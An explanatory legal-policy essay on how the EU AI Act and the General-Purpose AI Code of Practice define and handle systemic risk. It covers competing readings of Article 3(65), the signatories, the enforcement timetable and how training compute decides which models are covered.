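# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

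## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI, which the Parliament and the Council adopted on 13 June 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products or services such as a program that ranks job applicants. The Act sorts the uses of these systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices at the highest level, including social scoring. Below them are high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and marking exams, followed by uses with limited risk and those with minimal or no risk. A separate part, Chapter V, covers the models inside those products. It puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced models because of their "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which the Commission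 published on 10 July 2025, turns those duties into a working procedure with a list of risks to check.

The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added one. A law that classifies products by use is hard to apply to a model that can write software, summarise a medical file and draft a political speech.

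Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products, regardless of how the provider releases it. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not been released. A model is distinct from the product built on it. OpenAI's GPT models, for example, are general-purpose models, while ChatGPT is a system that runs on them. The "provider" is the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the Union market under its own name, for money or for free. A Californian or Chinese company that offers a model in the Union therefore has the same duties as a French one.

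### Two levels of duty

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 54 requires providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. Open-source models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and let anyone use and change them, are exempt from the two documentation duties and the need for a representative. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

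Article 55 adds a second level for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or covered models for short. A model enters this class through its capabilities, which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, or by a decision of the Commission. Its provider then has four more duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
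- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- to secure the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against attack.

The second duty, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, is the broadest and least defined. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out when the Code appeared that the Act leaves unclear what this means in practice. Two companies could read the same sentence and produce entirely different lists of dangers, tests and safeguards.

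### Risk, capability and systemic risk

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models depend mainly on three definitions. Their current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Article 3(2) defines "risk" as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever the best models improve.

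"Systemic risk", defined in Article 3(65), builds on both. It is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" with "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact may come from the models' reach, or from harm to any of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The harm may have happened already, or it may be one that people can reasonably foresee. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through other companies to the products and their users. Commentators dispute how these elements fit together. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left all these definitions unchanged.

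An AI risk can be named by the harm, the dangerous event that leads to it, or the model's capability. For an engineered disease, the harm might be thousands of deaths, the event is the release of the pathogen, and the capability is being able to guide an untrained person through making it. A list that mixes the three can easily count one danger several times, or omit a harm because nobody has tied a capability to it.

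### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

Article 56 made the AI Office responsible for getting codes of practice drawn up by 2 May 2025. The final text came about ten weeks late. According to the Commission's announcement, which Portugal Global reprinted, 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small firms, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups.

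The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Transparency chapter includes a form that providers can use to document their models. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is only for providers of covered models. From here on, "the Code" means the Safety and Security chapter unless the context shows otherwise.

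Nine of the 13 experts wrote the Safety and Security chapter. The title page of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists three chairs (the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake) and six vice-chairs. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models covered by the chapter. They also wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases.

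The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026, but by September 2026 its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Aleph Alpha from Germany and Cohere from Canada. The other twelve are mostly smaller or more specialised firms, such as the image-model developer Black Forest Labs.

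Eight names were no longer on the list of signatories, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. None of the eight (Lawise and Humane Technology, for example) is a major model developer, so their absence probably matters little for systemic risk. The length of the list is also a poor guide to how many covered models the Code reaches, because a provider with no covered model and no plans for one may still sign the Safety and Security Chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing. The FAQ sets no deadline for joining.

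xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed in part. It took on only the Safety and Security Chapter, a choice that Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July 2025, and it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For systemic risk, then, xAI stands where OpenAI and Google stand.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the Code brought "legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures going far beyond the Act, as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported. The complaint about scope carries limited weight for a company that doesn't sign, since only the Act binds it. In July 2026 Meta signed a different EU code, on AI-generated content, as PPC Land noted. No Chinese developer is on the September list either. Some signatories also had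 reservations. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the obligations it covers are compulsory. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, described the Code as a non-binding document that gives guidance on how providers can technically carry out their obligations. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

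A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards organisation adopts at the Commission's request. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. But Samwald and colleagues write in the chapter's opening Objectives that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

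Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act, only harmonised standards carry a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the standard complies with the duties it covers. Article 56, which deals with codes of practice, contains no such presumption. Some descriptions of the Code therefore overstate its legal effect, including CSET's, which said that the Code offers a presumption of conformity to companies that adhere to it.

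If a presumption of conformity applied, the AI Office would have to start a dispute from the position that the company complies and bring evidence against it. Without one, the company can point to everything it did under the Code, but the AI Office still has to decide whether that was enough. In principle, a signatory could follow the Code fully and still fall short of Article 55, and a company could meet all of the article's requirements without signing.

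The European Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance in other ways. CSET reasonably points out that the Code also indicates how much depth and rigour the Commission may expect from companies that use an alternative. So Meta can choose not to follow the Code, but it will probably have to explain why its own method is as good.

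The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Where the Code's own list of risks is in doubt, Samwald and colleagues direct signatories back to Articles 3(2) and 3(65) of the Act, so a dispute about the legal definition can extend to what a company has to test.

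### The timetable

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Code came out. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include the four models CSET gave as examples of covered models in July 2025: GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

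The amendments of July 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but the AI Office's full powers of investigation and enforcement took effect on schedule. Some companies took the amendments to mean a general delay, and FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, warned its members against that reading. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was already asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents.

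### The order of work

A signatory first draws up a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a covered model, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

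For each model the work then follows a fixed order, which Samwald and colleagues lay down in Measure 1.2 of the chapter:

1. **Identify.** The company lists the systemic risks that the model could give rise to. Four named risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (CBRN), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
2. **Analyse.** For each risk it gathers outside information, tests the model, works through how the harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
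3. **Judge.** It compares the result with criteria that it has set in its Framework and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. **Mitigate.** If the risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and goes back to the first step.
5. **Report.** It sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the risks it found, the safeguards it chose and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

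The company goes through the full process at least once before it places the model on the market, and again after certain important changes, but it need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still hold. In between, it runs lighter tests, often automated ones, at points chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of training or when it widens user access. It also monitors the model after release, and what it learns, including from serious incidents, can lead to another full assessment. Companies have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only under limited conditions, which CSET criticised as a serious restriction on public scrutiny.

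## Reading the legal definition of systemic risk

A signatory's first task is to identify a model's systemic risks, which depends on what the definition in Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act means. Only commas separate the definition's phrases, so the reader has to work out which phrase belongs to which. The definition sets three conditions: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

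The market condition mentions five interests, from public health to society as a whole. The words "due to" make harm to these interests a reason why a risk may have a significant impact on the Union market, and a regulator has to establish that impact. On a strict reading, a model could do serious harm to people's rights without giving rise to a systemic risk, if nobody could show an effect on the market. The models' reach is an alternative reason, so a model with a very large number of users might satisfy the market condition through reach alone. There must still be some potential harm, because Article 3(2) defines every risk by the probability and severity of harm.

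Short versions of the definition tend to lose this structure. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mentions the most advanced models and the Union market but leaves out the five interests. When *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) breaks the definition into its elements, it includes significance for rights, health, safety or society but leaves out the market element, which it criticises separately. The Commission's web page introducing the guidelines includes risks to fundamental rights and safety, and loss of control over a model, among the systemic risks. A company working from paragraph 5 would probably look for different dangers from one working from the web page.

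The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that come before its articles, contain another version of the definition. Under *Recital 111*, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Article 3(65) requires both the capabilities and the impact, while the recital accepts either, so a model with middling capabilities but an enormous number of users would meet only the recital's definition. The recital also leaves out harm to health, safety or rights. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles, but a recital cannot override an article, so Article 3(65) should prevail where they conflict. The wider wording still has some influence. Article 51 lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk if its "impact" is equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission's web page refers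 to the "most advanced or most impactful" models.

The value-chain condition concerns how a model's capabilities and flaws spread. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them. Nobody can see them all from a single application. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a bias in one popular language model, which can turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. They contrast this vertical spread with the horizontal spread among users that concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

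Bias fits the value-chain condition well. An engineered disease fits it less well, because one person with one chatbot account could do the damage without the risk passing through a chain of products. A regulator could answer that the dangerous capability reaches every downstream product and user, so the opportunity for misuse spreads even if a given attack involves a single user. That seems reasonable, but then almost any capability of a widely sold model would meet the condition, and which risks count as systemic would depend mostly on the other two conditions.

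### High-impact capabilities

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities only by whether they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, regardless of their impact. If the best models were ahead of others only at solving chess problems and writing poetry, those abilities would still qualify.

Theodoros Karathanasis, a researcher on AI law, considers the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" unclear and redundant, according to the summary of his 2025 Chair AI Regulation paper, *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. They leave readers unsure where a risk has to come from and how far it has to affect the internal market. He fears that providers will exploit the confusion, for example by conceding that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic.

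The charge of redundancy seems only half right. "High-impact" refers to a model's rank and "significant impact" to an effect on the market, so the terms mean different things, but the shared word makes it easy to read them as one test. Karathanasis also assesses risks by market impact and societal impact as separate factors, and adds a third for risks with both. That scheme is easier to apply than Article 3(65), but it is a different test, because Article 3(65) makes harm to society a ground for market impact.

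The required level also rises with the best models, as the European Commission accepts in paragraph 38 of its guidelines. In July 2025 the Code's chairs and vice-chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market, in the statement that the Future of Life Institute republished. All three now have stronger successors. Read literally, Article 3(64) no longer covers their capabilities, even though the models can do everything they could do in 2025. (The Act's presumption based on training computation may keep such a model in the covered class anyway.)

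Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem", in which a new release can take an older model out of the definition even though the same people keep using it for the same purposes. They add that if progress stalled and many models reached roughly the same level, it would become unclear which of them counted as the most advanced.

### Three readings of "specific"

The risks a company must assess depend above all on the meaning of "specific" in the legal definition. Hacker and colleagues set out three interpretations, which differ on what has to be special at the frontier (the most advanced models at a given time).

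Under what could be called the *category reading*, an entire category of risk must be unique to frontier models to count as systemic. Help with cyberattacks would count only if older models provided none.

On the *level reading*, the same kind of risk may exist elsewhere, but it must be much greater with frontier models. For example, older models may give a would-be attacker some help with a biological weapon, but if the newest models give much more, the risk is specific to the newest models.

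On the *presence reading*, a risk can be systemic if it comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if hundreds of lesser models have it too. Writing text and making images would be such capabilities, so large-scale discrimination and false information could be systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the level reading prevails, and their conclusion deserves some weight because they would like the law to be more open. They reject the category reading because older models already present most of the familiar kinds of risk, including support for cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and bioterrorism. Recital 110 strengthens this argument because it lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and offensive cyber capabilities as risks that need attention. It would be odd if the definition excluded these risks because some earlier model could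 also contribute to them a little.

Proponents of the level reading cite Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Risk in this sense comes in degrees, so one can ask whether a frontier model has more of it. Recital 110 supports this reading by describing systemic risks as increasing "with model capabilities and model reach".

Hacker and colleagues make three further points against the presence reading. First, the Code lists capabilities that are narrower and more dangerous than producing text, such as those for cyber offence. Second, Article 51 connects high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and training computation, which would make little sense if the term covered what nearly every model can do. Third, they read paragraphs 34 and 35 of the Commission's guidelines as assuming that high-impact capabilities exclude generic generative techniques.

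Paragraphs 34 and 35 concern a provider whose model has passed the Act's computation threshold and who wants to argue that it presents no systemic risk. Under paragraph 34, the provider may do so by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Paragraph 35 lists the evidence to include, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and advises adding details like the number of parameters, the expected use of tools and the context length (how much material the model can handle at once). Neither paragraph mentions generic text or image generation.

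Hacker and colleagues' inference is nevertheless sound. If ordinary text generation were a high-impact capability, every large language model would have it and no provider could use the argument that paragraph 34 allows. The evidence in paragraph 35 also serves to rank models against each other. Paragraph 5 would have been a more direct citation, because there the European Commission describes systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". None of these paragraphs binds the Court of Justice. They count against the presence reading but give no reason to choose the level reading over the category reading.

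Recital 110 also supports the level reading less than it first appears to. It lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy among the dangers, and it names a model's fairness and reliability as influences on systemic risk. Many of these problems are as bad or worse in older models, so a supporter of the presence reading could fairly ask why the legislators listed them if they meant the definition to exclude them. The best answer is probably that the recital lists risks that *could* be systemic, and that each must still pass the test in Article 3(65).

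### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a certain attack would harm 1,000 people. Without AI, the chance that someone carries it out in a given year is 1.0%. An older model raises the chance to 1.1% and a frontier model raises it to 3%. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm per year:

- without AI, 0.010 × 1,000 = 10 people;
- with the older model, 0.011 × 1,000 = 11 people;
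- with the frontier model, 0.030 × 1,000 = 30 people.

Now take a biased hiring tool that wrongly rejects 20,000 applicants a year, and assume that it does so whether it runs on an old model or a new one. The expected harm is 20,000 people in both cases. The three readings treat the attack and the hiring tool as follows:

| Reading of "specific" | Attack (11 with the older model, 30 at the frontier) | Hiring tool (20,000 with either model) |
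|---|---|---|
| Category: the kind of risk exists only at the frontier | Excluded | Excluded |
| Level: the risk is markedly higher at the frontier | Included | Excluded |
| Presence: frontier models have the capability | Included | Included |

The category reading excludes the attack because the older model already helps a little. The level reading includes the attack but excludes the hiring tool, although the tool affects far more people. A risk can therefore be very large in absolute terms and still not count as systemic under the level reading, which Hacker and colleagues explicitly accept. The number of people affected does not show which problem is worse, because being turned down for a job and being injured are different harms.

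The level reading also needs a measure of "markedly higher". Hacker and colleagues require a significant marginal increase but give no figure, and the size of the increase depends heavily on what is compared. In the example, total expected harm with the frontier model is about 2.7 times that with the older model, and a provider that wanted to play down the risk would quote this ratio. But the frontier model adds 20 people to the 10 at risk anyway, while the older model adds 1, so the frontier model's contribution is 20 times as large.

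Multiplying probability by severity is a choice too, because Article 3(2) refers to a "combination" of the two without specifying how to combine them. An attack that would harm a million people, with a yearly probability of 0.001%, also has an expected harm of 10, the same as the attack without AI. Many people would worry more about the attack on a million, and a regulator could reasonably give it more weight.

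The hiring tool could still fall within the definition if the facts changed. Suppose that a frontier model can run a whole recruitment process by itself, from the advertisement to the interview, and that five times as many employers use it. With the same rate of bias, it would wrongly reject 100,000 applicants, and much of the increase would come from the new capability. The level reading can therefore cover discrimination, but only if someone shows that frontier models make it substantially worse.

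The attack could stop counting as a systemic risk in the same way. If, three years later, an ordinary free model also raises the probability to 3% and the best new model cannot raise it further, expected harm is 30 with either model. More people can then get the dangerous help, but the risk is no longer specific to frontier models. Under a strict application of the level reading, providers would stop having to assess the danger once it became common.

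A last question is whether to calculate the risk before or after safeguards. If a provider trained its model to refuse nearly all requests for help with the attack, the probability might fall from 3% to 1.1%. Hacker and colleagues suggest that a model with near-perfect guardrails might have high-impact capabilities and yet present no systemic risk. The European Commission disagrees. Under paragraph 40 of its guidelines, existing or planned safeguards are no reason to leave a model out of the covered class, because the model still poses the risks and its provider must keep assessing and reducing them. The Commission's approach is easier to defend, because a company could otherwise use a safeguard to escape the duty to check that the safeguard works. Under that approach, the 3% figure would determine whether the risk in the example is systemic, and the 1.1% figure would matter only for deciding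 whether the company had reduced it enough.

### The dispute over the "Union market"

To count as systemic, a risk that is specific to frontier capabilities must also affect the Union market. Hacker and colleagues describe a narrow and a broad reading of this requirement.

On the narrow view, an impact on the market means an effect on economic and commercial interests, something like lost trade, disrupted supply or damage to competition. Discrimination, false information and environmental damage would often be hard to express in those terms. Support for this view comes from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market, and from the Act's design, which is based on product safety law.

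On the broad view, which Hacker and colleagues favour, the Union market is a legal order created by the EU's treaties and laws, and it includes fundamental rights as well as buying and selling. A serious effect on those rights would then also be an effect on the market. They point to the Act's stated aim of protecting fundamental rights and to the many uses it regulates that have little to do with commerce. They also cite the definition itself, under which negative effects on fundamental rights can cause an impact on the market. They concede that this wording does not settle the matter, because the impact on the market must still be shown separately.

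Like the AI Act, the DSA is based on Article 114, yet its provisions on systemic risk contain no market condition. Hacker and colleagues conclude that Article 114 did not force legislators to include one in the AI Act. A supporter of the narrow view could reply that, since legislators left the condition out of the DSA, they must have meant something by adding it to the AI Act.

The narrow view gives strange results in the worked example. An attack that injures 1,000 people in one city might barely affect the economy of a union of about 450 million people. If the market condition required a large economic loss, the attack might not count as a systemic risk, even though safety and public security are both on the Act's list. The hiring tool would arguably meet the condition more easily, because it distorts who gets which job. Probably nobody drafting the provision wanted that outcome.

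The broad view has the opposite weakness. If every serious harm to a listed interest is also an impact on the market, the market condition adds almost nothing. The condition might instead require only that the effects be significant within the EU. Elsewhere in the Act, "Union market" mainly indicates a place. Article 3(9), for example, defines placing a model on the market as first making it available on the Union market. This interpretation would give the condition some purpose without requiring a provider to estimate the monetary cost of discrimination, though "impact on the Union market" is an awkward way of saying "impact in the Union".

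### Systemic risk in finance

The term "systemic risk" was already used in banking, with a different meaning. During the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of local banks set off further failures across the financial system. Studies of such episodes led the economists George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott to define systemic risk as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in its individual parts. After the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz stressed how one event starts a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Hacker and colleagues quote both definitions, along with one from a 2010 EU regulation, which defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy.

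All three definitions identify a system that might fail. Article 3(65) instead defines systemic risk by its source (a frontier capability), the size of its effect and its ability to spread through products. The attack in the worked example could injure 1,000 people at once without causing any further failure. It would not be systemic in the financial sense, but it could be under the AI Act.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose dozens of banks use modest, similar models to decide when to sell, and in a crisis all the models recommend selling on the same day. Hacker and colleagues describe this kind of correlated failure as a central form of systemic risk. None of the models has to be advanced, so the frontier requirement would probably exclude this case. They criticize the Act for focusing on the properties of one component, when decades of finance research have concentrated on the connections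 between components.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk in finance arises inside the system, from banks' dependence on one another, while risks from general-purpose models also come from outside, through a model's interaction with elections, health care, public infrastructure and other parts of society. This makes the concept much wider. It also makes the risk harder to measure, because many of the feared harms from AI have no record comparable to the past financial crises that economists can study in detail.

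The last item in Recital 110 comes close to the older sense. It refers to an event that leads to a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community. But it is one item in a long list, and Article 3(65) does not require a chain reaction.

In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's watchdog for financial stability, published its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models*. The warning cites the AI Act among the relevant laws, concludes that defensive efforts by single entities would not be enough, and calls for a coordinated response from AI providers, software and security firms, open-source maintainers, financial institutions and public authorities. Both the financial definition of systemic risk and the AI Act's could apply here, because the danger comes from a frontier capability and the financial system might fail. The case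 also shows a practical limit of a duty that falls on one provider at a time. An AI company can test how well its model breaks into a bank's software, but it usually cannot find out how many other banks run the same software.

### Uncertainty in the law

Carey's more fundamental objection is that legislators used systemic risk as a stand-in for their uncertainty about what general-purpose models would do. He argues that the Act made this uncertainty a permanent part of the law rather than removing it, which he calls institutionalised uncertainty.

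He argues that risk-based law depends on experts to identify the dangers, and that knowledge about these models may not be advanced enough for that. He compares this to the EU's fishing rules. Lawmakers set the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists believed this would protect the stock. Experts later questioned the policy, since catching the large fish left a genetically poorer stock for breeding. Lawmakers can therefore write a scientific assumption into law just before scientists abandon it.

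Carey criticises Article 3(64) as recursive, because it defines high capabilities as whichever are highest at the time. Anyone applying it has to look at existing models, although its purpose is to prevent future harm. A company planning a model cannot tell from the definition which risks will be specific to that model in a year's time. This leaves the real decisions to those who draw up codes of practice and to developers, who may favour risks they can measure with technical tests.

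The point about looking backwards is convincing. The point about delegation is weaker than it was, because Carey was writing about drafts of the Code. The final version limits signatories' freedom considerably by requiring them to assess four named risks, whatever they think of the definition. Signatories keep more discretion over other risks, so his concern still applies there. Carey objects to the concept the legislators chose, and doesn't argue for leaving the models unregulated.

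Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act treats systemic risk as a settled regulatory concept when specialists still dispute it. It also faults the Act for stopping short of ideas such as alignment and control. This second criticism is partly exaggerated, since Recital 110 mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but the Act's articles contain nothing as concrete.

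Lawyers have begun to document these disagreements systematically. In April 2026 the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Institute for Law & AI launched the Cambridge Commentary, the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, explains in the institute's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. The contributors therefore set out the strongest arguments on each side and say when they prefer one. The Commentary started with Chapter V, which contains the duties that depend on Article 3(65).

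### For and against a definition limited to the frontier

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Safety and Security chapter defended the restriction, calling specificity to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They urged the Commission to publish enforcement priorities making clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Their assumption that the chapter would concern only a handful of providers depended on this restriction.

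There are good practical reasons for the restriction. People have the least experience with the newest capabilities, and the company that trained the model is usually the first to be able to test them. Schwab and colleagues' argument about inheritance supports acting at the model level, since a dangerous capability missed in training passes into every product built on the model. A safeguard also achieves more when attackers have no easy substitute for the model. If a free older model gives them the same help, making the newest model refuse will prevent few attacks. Other rules may deal with the remaining harms. The AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk systems, so their makers have separate duties even if bias in the underlying model is not a systemic risk. That protection is incomplete for now, because the July 2026 amendments postponed many of the high-risk rules.

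Hacker and colleagues argue that Article 3(65) is wrong to suggest that only the most advanced models can create systemic risk. Image models well behind the frontier have produced fake nude pictures of real people, and old AI systems in banks have caused recurring failures. The DSA avoids this problem because its extra duties depend on a platform's size, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a platform doesn't escape them when a more advanced competitor appears.

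The Act combines the question of what a systemic risk is with the question of which companies have to deal with it. One proposal is to separate them. The law could define systemic risk by the scale and spread of the harm, then limit the duties to certain models based on computation, benchmark results, release date or company size. This would not require imposing the same duties on every small developer. The law could also state that the limit exists to spare smaller firms, provide a clear rule or concentrate enforcement where it is most useful.

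This would address much of the argument for the restriction, since the number of companies with extra duties could stay small. It would not fully satisfy the chairs, because OpenAI or Google would have to assess every large harm their models might cause, including harms that older models cause just as often, and this could be much more work. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a frontier developer should be responsible for all of its model's serious risks or only for the risk the model adds, and less about which companies to regulate. Unless legislators rewrite Article 3(65), a broader reading would have to come from the Commission's enforcement or, eventually, from the Court of Justice.

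## Deciding which models are covered

A provider has to work out whether its model is covered before it lists any risks, and usually before it starts training. Under Article 51, a model is covered if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

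The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 left the choice of those tools and benchmarks to later legislation. In practice, the first route therefore depends on Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The July 2026 amendments changed neither this rule nor the procedure around it. Amended passages are labelled in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* contain no such labels.

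### Estimating training compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with decimal points, such as 3.5 × 7.1, an example from *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024). The threshold is ten trillion trillion FLOPs. A developer with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their theoretical maximum speed, would reach it in a little over three weeks.

For a "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission accepts a common approximation:

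training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that the model learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Two models trained on the same 15 trillion tokens can fall on opposite sides of the line:

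- with 400 billion parameters, 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold;
- with 70 billion parameters, 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

Both closely resemble real models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and it places Llama-3 70B just under the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters, but the smaller model would also cross it if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

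The formula leaves out much of the computation that the law counts. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and under the guidelines a provider should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. If the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model uses another 4 × 10^24 operations for fine-tuning and private synthetic data, the total rises to 1.03 × 10^25, and the model is presumed to be at the frontier. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula can instead give too high a figure.

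Other computation does not count toward the legal total. Providers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a separate model that scores answers. They can also leave out the training of the "parent" in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The guidelines' annex lists this exclusion, although the law firm DLA Piper wrote that providers of distilled models must take the original model's computation into account. A small model can therefore gain some of a large model's ability without most of the large model's computation counting toward its total.

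The total also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 improve their answers by computing for longer after the user has asked. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives this as one reason why training compute now tracks capability less well. The study still considers training compute the best proxy available before release, because a developer can estimate it in advance and outsiders can in principle check it. For now, little of this checking happens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on figures that companies report themselves. The Commission allows these figures a 30% margin of error, so a provider could estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

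### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total computation before the main training run begins, since companies plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking the total, including after release. In the notification, the provider gives the amount of computation to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that amount.

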